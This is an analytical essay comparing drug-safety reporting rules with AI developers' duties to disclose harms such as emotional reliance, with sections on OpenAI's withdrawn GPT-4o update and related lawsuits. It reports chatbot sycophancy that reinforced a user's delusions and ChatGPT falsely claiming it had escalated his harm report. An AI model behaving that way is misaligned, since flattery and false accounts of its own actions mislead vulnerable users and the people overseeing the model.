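A developer can also give up control over what a study concludes. In the 2020 election research, Meta agreed that the outside academics would have the final say over the papers' conclusions, and that it could not block publication because it disliked a finding. The academics registered their plans before analysing the data. Meta still decided what data existed and employed some of the researchers, so the arrangement was not fully independent. But because of the agreement, the study's finding that people were slightly happier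 without Facebook was published.

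## Reports of harm after release and the legal duty to disclose them

If a company never studies a harm, or keeps its study private, the public may still learn of the harm from the people who suffered it. Patients can report harm from medicines through an official system, while chatbot users are mostly limited to contacting the company's support address, clicking a thumbs-down button or going to court.

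### From one patient's complaint to a public record

If a woman taking a new sleeping pill finds that she cannot remember driving to work, she or her doctor can report this to the FDA or to the company that makes the pill, without showing that the pill caused it. The federal rule on company reports, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related".

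The company must review reports of harm from any source. If a case is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. It must also investigate the case promptly and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Other cases go into periodic reports, due every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year.

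Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. Another event can also count as serious if it puts the patient in danger of one of these, and the rule's examples include drug dependency. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, even if pharmacologists had predicted it, or if it is more severe than the label describes. If the label mentions only hepatitis, a case in which liver tissue dies is unexpected.

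These definitions give companies a small incentive to disclose harms. Once a harm is on the label, the company no longer has to report further cases of the same severity to the FDA within 15 days and can include them in its periodic report instead.

Each report gives the patient's age and sex, the dose, the dates and any other medicines. It also records whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether they returned when the patient started again. Symptoms that stop and return in this way are usually the best evidence of cause that a single case can offer. A chatbot user could provide the same information by stopping for a month, starting again, and reporting whether the symptoms changed each time.

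The company must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug if the company fails to keep them or to report. The FDA publishes the reports, without patients' names, in a searchable database, and every quarter it lists the possible safety signals it is evaluating.

### Finding a signal in the reports

With so many reports, regulators need a way to decide which to investigate. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. Here are some invented figures for the sleeping pill.

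| | Reports of memory loss | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeping pill | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Memory loss makes up 3% of the reports about the pill (30 of 1,000) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000).

PRR = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Stephen Evans and colleagues published a widely used rule of thumb in 2001 for deciding when to investigate. The PRR must be at least 2, there must be at least three cases, and the chi-squared value must be at least 4 (roughly, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance). The pill easily meets all three criteria, with 30 cases and a chi-squared value of about 39.

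These reports don't show that the pill causes memory loss. People who sleep badly often have trouble remembering things even without a pill, so the illness itself could explain them.

The ratio also compares reports with other reports, not with the number of people who took the drug. The PRR would be 3 whether thirty cases came from 50,000 patients (about 1 in 1,700) or from 5 million (about 1 in 170,000).

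Publicity can change the ratio too. Suppose a television programme about the pill prompts 30 more patients to report memory loss. The share rises to 60 ÷ 1,030, or 5.8%, and the PRR nearly doubles, although the pill has harmed nobody new. Reports of other side effects can lower the ratio. If the pill causes a lot of nausea and 2,000 extra reports of it arrive, memory loss falls to 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1%. The PRR is then 1, so there is no longer a signal.

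A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a reason to run a proper study, such as the Chantix trial the FDA ordered after reports of psychiatric symptoms.

Nobody can calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for chatbots, because no regulator pools complaints about them and classifies them using agreed terms. A regulator that did could check whether losing touch with friends makes up a larger share of complaints about one chatbot than about others. The regulator would still miss most cases, because few people notice such a gradual change or blame a chatbot for it.

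### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

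OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

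Before launch, the update did well in the prepared tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

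OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, which OpenAI had named as a risk in the GPT-4o system card more than eight months earlier, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users.

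OpenAI detected the problem and replaced the model everywhere in under a week, which few drug companies could do with a drug. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread public complaints from users. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

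But the speed depended on the kind of harm. Users could see the flattery at once, but they can't see a slow harm such as emotional reliance that quickly.

The episode also showed that system cards can become outdated. OpenAI wrote cards for big launches, and it did not proactively announce this update because it had expected the changes to be subtle. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so the GPT-4o card available in April 2025 described a much earlier version of the model.

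OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the figures looked good. It also said it would list known limitations when it announced updates. It did not say how serious a problem had to be to block a launch, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI broke its promise by releasing GPT-5.1 despite its lower scores on emotional reliance.

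### Allan Brooks tries to report his case

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had founded a recruiting business, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. According to his lawsuit (Tech Justice Law Project, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI*, 2025), the chatbot convinced him over the next 21 days that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He spent more than 300 hours on it in that time, forgot to eat, and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discoveries were real, and it reassured him each time. He began to recover after asking Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at close to zero.

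All this happened after OpenAI withdrew the April update. One case cannot show how common such episodes were, but it suggests that withdrawing the update did not solve the whole problem.

Brooks then tried to report what had happened so that OpenAI could protect other users. He started with ChatGPT, which falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review, that it had manually triggered an internal alert, and that OpenAI's staff would treat the matter as a "high-severity incident". Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT cannot do these things. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

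Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories. He replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for someone on the safety or legal team. OpenAI replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested he use the thumbs-down button. He sent more detail, with files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had read them. According to the lawsuit, a support agent eventually wrote that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

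Adler is sympathetic to the support team, because it receives an enormous number of questions and most of its staff have no training in helping people in crisis. Still, a drug company must have written procedures for receiving and evaluating reports of harm. If Brooks had sent a similar email about a pill, the company would have had to decide whether his case was serious. He was not in hospital, but the federal rule also covers significant disability, which it defines as a "substantial disruption" of normal life. Three weeks of barely eating, sleeping or working might well qualify. If it did, the company would have had 15 days to tell the FDA, unless the label already listed the effect. OpenAI had no such deadline and no regulator to report to.

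OpenAI might have found the case without Brooks's help. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one of the conversations, with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83% of those messages for validating Brooks too much, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was special. However, the classifiers would reliably alert OpenAI to such cases only if they rarely flagged harmless conversations.

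### The people who read distressing chats

A chatbot developer may already have evidence of a harm before anybody reports it, because the conversation is on its servers, whereas a drug company usually learns of a harm only from a report. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI over his death. OpenAI's systems had classed 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025).

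Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that for some time OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In 2026, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a "tiny group" at the company that now read disturbing conversations but could not keep up with the millions of messages it had to go through.

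The difficulty she points to is real, since a user who confides in a chatbot may not want even a well-meaning stranger to read what he wrote, and a much larger team would intrude on many more people. But without revealing what anyone wrote, OpenAI could publish how many conversations its staff review each month, how many concern attachment or distress, and how long users wait for a response.

### What the disclosure laws cover

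Several governments now require AI developers to disclose risks or incidents, but mostly for sudden disasters or for suicide.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, the same limit as in the drug rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve something such as help with a biological weapon, an AI-run cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Because separate harms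 do not count as a single incident, the definition excludes a million people each losing a friend, as well as suicides in different families, even if the same chatbot played a part in all of them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but also focuses on large-scale disasters. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its safety framework will have little reason to ask about emotional reliance if the framework does not mention it.

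California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, comes closer. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This definition may well include ChatGPT, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

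The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the chatbot may have become better at noticing distress, or more users may be in distress. The report will not cover people who are attached to the chatbot but not suicidal, and they are probably the majority of those who rely on one emotionally.

In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers large-scale or high-stakes distortion of people's beliefs and behaviour, so it would not normally include a user's fondness for a chatbot. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but a developer could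 decide either way on whether emotional reliance is one.

The code's rules on serious incidents are more promising. They cover serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, and signatories must report such harm to the EU's AI Office within 15 days. A user's hospitalization for delusions could count, provided the developer learned of it and accepted that its model was involved. The report goes to the regulator, so the public might not hear about the case.

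China has gone furthest in addressing users' reliance on AI. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider must assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if it finds extreme emotions or addiction. It may not make replacing users' social contact a design goal, and it must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a service has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, the provider must also submit a security assessment to the provincial regulator, covering, among other things, how long people use the service and how the provider handles high-risk users.

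The table summarizes how each set of rules treats emotional reliance.

| Rules | Must the developer assess it? | Must it report cases to a government? | Must it publish anything about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | No | No, only the number of crisis referrals and its suicide protocols | No, only its suicide protocol |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
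| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| EU code of practice | Only if it considers reliance a systemic risk | Only if serious harm to health results | At most a summary |
| China, December 2025 draft | Yes | Not case by case, but larger services submit an assessment | No |

The Chinese approach also has an obvious drawback. To assess how dependent each user is, a company has to monitor people's emotions continuously, and the regulator that receives its assessment also polices what people may say online. A developer could learn much of the same by surveying volunteers.

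Existing law lets American regulators demand information from AI companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain to the agency how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies did not have to publish their answers.

### Can a warning be used against the company that gives it?

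Because developers have few legal duties to disclose, most disclosure about emotional reliance is voluntary, and a company's lawyers may advise against it. In a failure-to-warn suit, an injured user argues that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not adequately warn him. A system card that names the danger gives him proof that the company knew, while a rival that never looked into the danger has created no such document.

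The suits against OpenAI show that this worry is reasonable, because the plaintiffs' lawyers use statements that OpenAI or its employee did not have to make. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and contributed to his suicide attempt in March 2025. To show what OpenAI knew, his lawyers cite its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its 2025 research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness. Brooks's lawyers quote OpenAI's explanation of how the April 2025 update had weakened its safeguards against sycophancy, and the support agent's admission of a "critical failure".

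Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Lines complaint gives 0.07% of 800 million users as about 800,000 people, but the correct figure is 560,000. OpenAI published the 0.07% estimate in October 2025, seven months after Lines's suicide attempt, so it does not show what the company knew at the time. The complaint also cites a 27% pass rate on deliberately difficult test conversations as evidence that GPT-4o probably gave bad replies in 73% of critical conversations with real users, but a test made of hard cases can't establish that rate. The August 2024 card would be better evidence of what OpenAI knew about reliance, because it came out more than seven months before Lines was harmed and concerned the same model.

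But silence gives a company only limited legal protection. Under California's strict liability rule, as the complaint describes it, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" from the science of the time. Since OpenAI's card and the studies of 2025 are public, any chatbot developer, not only OpenAI, would now struggle to claim that nobody could have known about emotional reliance.

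A harm left out of a card can still come up in court, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents. The public learned of Meta's Project Mercury through a lawsuit, for example. A jury might be harsher on a company that studied a harm and hid the result than on one that published it.

A developer that stays silent about a risk can also face a separate claim that it misled consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it was dangerous. On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according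 to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) reports that the suits also allege that the chatbot fosters emotional dependency. Evidence that it told users about the risk plainly and early would help OpenAI answer such a claim.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states respond that it is far from clear whether the current version is any safer. The claims in all of these suits are allegations that OpenAI can contest, not findings by a court.

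A company may be in the worst legal position when it records a danger in a system card, which hardly any users read, and says nothing about it in the product. The card is evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it doesn't warn users who never read it. Lines alleges that a proper warning would have helped him cut down his use and led his family and friends to monitor it. OpenAI could reply that a man in a manic episode would have ignored any warning, but that would not answer the point about his family. A developer worried about its card would do better to repeat the warning in the app than to delete it from the card.

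OpenAI has continued to make disclosures while facing lawsuits. It published its estimates of psychosis, suicidal planning and attachment in October 2025, two months after Raine's parents sued. Ten days later, lawyers filed seven more suits, which Tech Justice Law Project lists. Within a week of those seven filings, OpenAI published unfavourable scores for GPT-5.1. The Superior Court of California has since grouped several of the suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This is only one company, and outsiders cannot see what its lawyers persuaded it to leave out.

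The effect of liability probably depends on what a company is disclosing. Repeating that users "might" become attached to a chatbot adds little legal risk, because everyone already knows it, but a study showing that 2% of a company's own heavy users had lost touch with their friends would add a lot. Developers who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to name a harm vaguely and not measure it. The sums are large enough to matter. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of its social networks, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

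### How drug law handles the same incentive

Drug companies face failure-to-warn suits too, and they have just as much reason to avoid creating evidence against themselves. The law deals with this mainly by requiring every company to report serious unexpected cases, so filing a report doesn't make one company look guiltier than another. Failing to file is itself an offence.

The federal rule also provides that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did. This disclaimer fits the purpose of the reports, because companies would file very few if they had to be sure of the cause first. A plaintiff may still use a report to show what the company had heard and when. The disclaimer does not cover an AI developer's system card.

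Under a more general rule of evidence, a plaintiff in federal court usually cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury, such as a new warning, to prove that the original product was defective or the company negligent. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to add a warning because doing so could look like an admission that it should have acted sooner. The rule helps OpenAI less in California's courts, because the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that California's version does not apply to strict liability claims. Neither version would cover a card published before the injury.

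The Supreme Court has given drug companies a further reason to be open with the FDA. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and the Court held that the FDA's approval of the label did not prevent her from suing. Under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a company can escape such a suit only if it shows that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA said it would not approve one. An AI developer in the United States could not get similar protection for omitting a warning about emotional reliance, because no agency approves the wording of its warnings.

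## The case for and against applying drug-safety rules

Legislatures require drug companies to disclose suspected harms, but hardly any have imposed a similar duty on AI developers. Anyone who wants developers to follow drug-safety rules therefore has to show that the rules would work for a chatbot. The argument below covers only disclosure rules, which would not require developers to seek permission before releasing a model.

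1. Some harms appear only when many people use a product for a long time.
2. The developer sees the earliest evidence of those harms.
3. A developer is more likely to follow up a suspected harm if it has to put the harm in a fixed category, set dates for a study and publish the study's status.
4. The cost of doing this is bearable.
5. Developers should therefore disclose anticipated harms in this form.

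The conclusion also assumes that a company should take affordable steps to find out whether its product hurts people. Few developers would deny this in public, and most of the dispute is about the first four premises.

### Models that change every month

There is good evidence that testing before release can miss serious harms. About 4% of new drugs leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. General-purpose AI is at least as hard to test in advance. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the same model can behave very differently depending on how people adapt and prompt it, so anyone who tests only the model may misjudge where harm will occur.

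Critics reply that a chatbot will have changed by the time anyone has studied its effects. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants often compared AI to drugs. The paper calls the comparison useful but warns that software updates and retraining can change an AI system while it is in use. It adds that researchers can still measure the effects such a system causes.

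One way to do so is to study the service as a whole. Suppose a company gives its assistant to half of 10,000 volunteers now and to the other half in six months, and updates the model five times in between. The trial could show whether having the assistant, updates included, led people to see less of their friends. That overall effect matters more to someone deciding whether to subscribe than the effects of each version, which the trial could not separate.

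*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that drug regulators require a new review when a drug's formulation changes significantly, and suggests a similar rule for major modifications of AI models if models ever need approval. Without an approval system, a developer could still review its list of suspected harms at each major update and state which earlier findings it thinks still apply.

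A new version of a chatbot would have to be compared with the one that researchers last studied, because small changes add up. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes this problem in American medical devices, where a company can win faster approval by showing that its device resembles an approved one. Over several generations, some devices have become very different from the original. A chatbot could also become very different from the version studied after five minor updates.

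Updates can also hurt people directly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, the share on ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33%. Reddit users are not typical, and some may simply have disliked the new version. Still, unlike a drug company, a chatbot developer can change a product overnight for people already using it, so frequent updates are partly a reason for closer monitoring.

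### No dose and no agreed diagnosis

The second premise is true in one sense, since the developer has the conversations and outsiders have to ask for them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relied on 185 accounts from people who chose to come forward, because no surveillance data existed. Such a sample cannot show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

But chatbot transcripts don't describe dose and harm in standard terms, as medical records do. A report about a drug might describe 50 milligrams a day and a heart attack, and doctors know what both mean. No one has settled whether a chatbot's dose should be measured by minutes, messages or how personal the conversation gets. Emotional reliance is not a diagnosis, and researchers disagree even about more dramatic conditions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) examines whether "AI psychosis" should count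 as a distinct illness.

Some researchers have responded by measuring risk instead of harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that nobody can monitor psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances. They built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that they regard as risk factors. Averaged across the behaviours, the best detector was right about 86% of the replies it flagged and caught 76% of those it should have. It sends only a small share of replies to a large language model for a second look, which keeps running costs low. However, like OpenAI's scores for replies, it measures the chatbot's behaviour and not the effect on users.

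Drug researchers often manage with crude measures, so the lack of a clear dose for chatbots is a smaller problem than it sounds. In their study of the painkiller rofecoxib, Moslemzadeh and colleagues counted anyone with a prescription in the previous three months as a current user, although they could not know who had taken the pills. They linked the drug to heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, even though the increase in risk was almost the same at lower doses (19%) and higher ones (17%). A chatbot developer has far better data, because it can log how long each person uses its product.

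The lack of a diagnosis is a bigger problem, but researchers need only an outcome they can count, such as how often someone met a friend last month. Developers lack a common vocabulary like the one drug regulators use to code side effects. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a preliminary classification of chatbot harms that includes emotional dependence and social withdrawal. Until developers agree on something like it, their figures for reliance will not be comparable.

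So the second premise holds only in a weak form. The developer gets the earliest hints of harm, but it can't know whether any users are worse off without asking them.

### No regulator to withhold approval

The third premise relies on the record of drug studies, which is mixed but shows companies publishing more of their results when the law requires it. Critics can fairly ask how much of that increase comes from the categories and dates, and how much from the agency that enforces them. The AI Now Institute points out that review before sale requires the manufacturer to prove that a product is safe, instead of leaving the public to discover that it isn't. A developer that doesn't need approval could fill in the form carelessly or leave it blank, as most people who upload models to Hugging Face do with the section on risks.

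This is a strong objection to purely voluntary disclosure. Companies can face criticism for missing a date even without a regulator, as xAI did when its safety framework was late. But criticism works best on companies that journalists follow, and it would do little to make a company report an unwelcome result accurately.

A legislature could require the form without creating an approval system. California already makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It could extend this requirement to suspected harms to users' relationships and mental health, and fine developers that miss a published date. This would be weaker than the drug system, in which a company has to return to the same agency with its next product.

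### Rofecoxib

One objection to applying drug-safety rules is that disclosure has failed even with a powerful regulator. The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) reports that the approval was based on trials of three to six months in patients with a low risk of heart disease.

A warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib's effects on the stomach with those of an older painkiller, naproxen. Among 8,076 patients followed for a median of nine months, 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it. Merck did not run a trial to test its explanation,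 and the FDA did not require one.

In 2002 the FDA added information about heart attacks to the label, but outside the warnings section. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

The answer finally came from a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Among its 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those taking the drug had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, after more than 80 million people had used it.

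Estimates of the harm vary widely. Graham estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in his own study. Using the risks seen in Merck's trials, he calculated 88,000 to 139,000 cases in the United States, 30% to 40% of them probably fatal. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the hearing.

In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote on Merck's behalf that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false". Merck later agreed to pay $950 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. The company pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA had not yet approved, and settled civil allegations, including that it had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety.

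Reports from doctors and patients were little help, because a doctor who saw a heart attack in an older patient had no particular reason to blame a painkiller. The World Health Organization's database received its first report of a heart attack in which rofecoxib was the suspected cause in late 2003. The total crossed the usual threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

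Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that British doctors' records could have revealed the danger within two years of the drug's launch there. They compared each patient's prescriptions shortly before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's prescriptions months earlier. But they knew what to look for, while a regulator checking hundreds of drugs for hundreds of possible harms would also have had to investigate many false alarms.

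The rofecoxib case does not refute the third premise. The VIGOR results were public for almost four years, but there was no trial with a set deadline to test Merck's explanation. The FDA gained its current power to order such trials only in 2008.

The case does reveal a weakness in the argument, though. A company with a best-selling product will look for an innocent explanation of a bad result, and it can put that explanation in a disclosure form. If chatbot use is linked to loneliness, the obvious innocent explanation is that lonely people use chatbots more. That may well be true, as Merck's theory might have been, but repeating it in each new system card would not test it. A disclosure form would be harder to misuse if the developer had to state in advance which result would make it change the product.

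### Warnings that nobody reads

The fourth premise is that developers can bear the burden, financial and otherwise. A trial with 10,000 volunteers might cost $2 million if each volunteer received $100 and other expenses were $1 million. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a start-up with ten employees could not. A law could require every developer to list suspected harms but only large developers to run trials.

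A list of anticipated harms could become a burden to its readers. *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, an article in Psychiatric News, describes how Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on 5,602 American drug labels in 2011. The median label listed 49 side effects, the average was about 70, and one label listed 525. Newer drugs had more than older ones, and FDA guidance from 2006 meant to discourage exhaustive lists did not appear to have shortened them. The study did not test how much readers absorb, but probably few patients or doctors take in 525 side effects.

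If AI developers also published long lists of possible harms, readers could miss a serious one, such as emotional reliance, among minor ones like eye strain and bad recipes. The usual remedy is to rank the warnings. A doctor in a hurry can then read a drug label's boxed warning and skip the rest. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* examined 1,164 drug labels and found that 31.5% had a boxed warning. Only 12% of all the side-effect terms in the labels appeared in a boxed warning.

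Lists also need pruning. Duke wanted the FDA to require companies to keep reassessing the evidence for side effects with no clear causal link. An AI developer could go further and limit its main list to ten harms, so that it would then have to drop one to add another. It should publish its reason for each removal, because otherwise it could use the limit as an excuse to drop an embarrassing harm.

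### Benefits to lonely users

A warning can also do harm by putting people off something that helps them. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper mostly about the dangers of chatbots, accepts that many people stand to benefit from using them for low-level psychological support. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may have nobody else to talk to. If a warning frightens him into stopping, as the Chantix warning may have frightened some smokers off the drug, he could become lonelier.

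This is a good reason to word warnings carefully and list possible benefits beside the suspected harm, but it doesn't justify saying nothing, because nobody yet knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) describes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause it across the population. A study should be able to detect either benefits or harms, and should report results separately for people who were isolated at the start, because a chatbot might help them but hurt people with close friends.

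### Who has proposed borrowing from medicine

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, called for much more than disclosure. In 2023, after interviewing 20 experts, it proposed that developers of foundation models (general models that other products build on) should need a regulator's approval before releasing them. It also proposed an ombudsman to take complaints and a requirement that developers document incidents and near misses.

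The institute acknowledged the FDA's limits. Complying with FDA rules is expensive, which favours large companies. The agency mostly assesses narrow uses and can miss effects on society. It also depends on industry for expertise, and around a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over five years.

The AI Now Institute (2024) considers the idea of an "FDA for AI" too blunt, and argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the underlying models. AI Now has the stronger case on emotional reliance, because the same model can run both an errand service and an artificial girlfriend, and a developer should expect different harms from each. Each product should therefore have its own disclosure entry, including OpenAI's dots, which would have had one under this rule.

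Others have focused on what happens after release. Peter Embi coined the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, looked for an AI version of each main drug-safety practice. Instead of stopping and restarting a drug to see whether it caused a reaction, they suggest reproducing the error and then removing parts of the system to find the one responsible. This method suits software that misreads a scan, but it would not work for effects on a person's friendships over six months, because nobody can rerun those months.

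Reports can also improve later tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites reports in an FDA database that medical devices were failing for some racial groups. These reports led to new guidance on whom companies should include in their trials.

Several proposals from 2026 deal with chatbots and mental health:

- *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests extending the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report side effects of medicines.
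- *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to family members, who may notice that someone is withdrawing before he does.
- *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymized data on borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, and to publish their safety experiments whatever the outcome.
- *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a regulator can run the reporting system itself, which helps if the company is part of the problem.

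Any of these might have given Allan Brooks somewhere to send his report. But they mainly collect reports of harms that somebody has already noticed, whereas a disclosure entry would commit the developer to looking for a harm.

### Aviation and software as rival models

Some people would rather borrow from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in the United States for pilots and others to report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A similar system for AI would ease the fear that an honest report will lead to a lawsuit. It might suit a developer's own staff, such as the OpenAI testers who had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *An Echo Chamber of One* borrows the idea of the flight recorder, proposing secure conversation logs that investigators could consult after a disaster.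 Both ideas depend on someone recognizing that an incident has happened.

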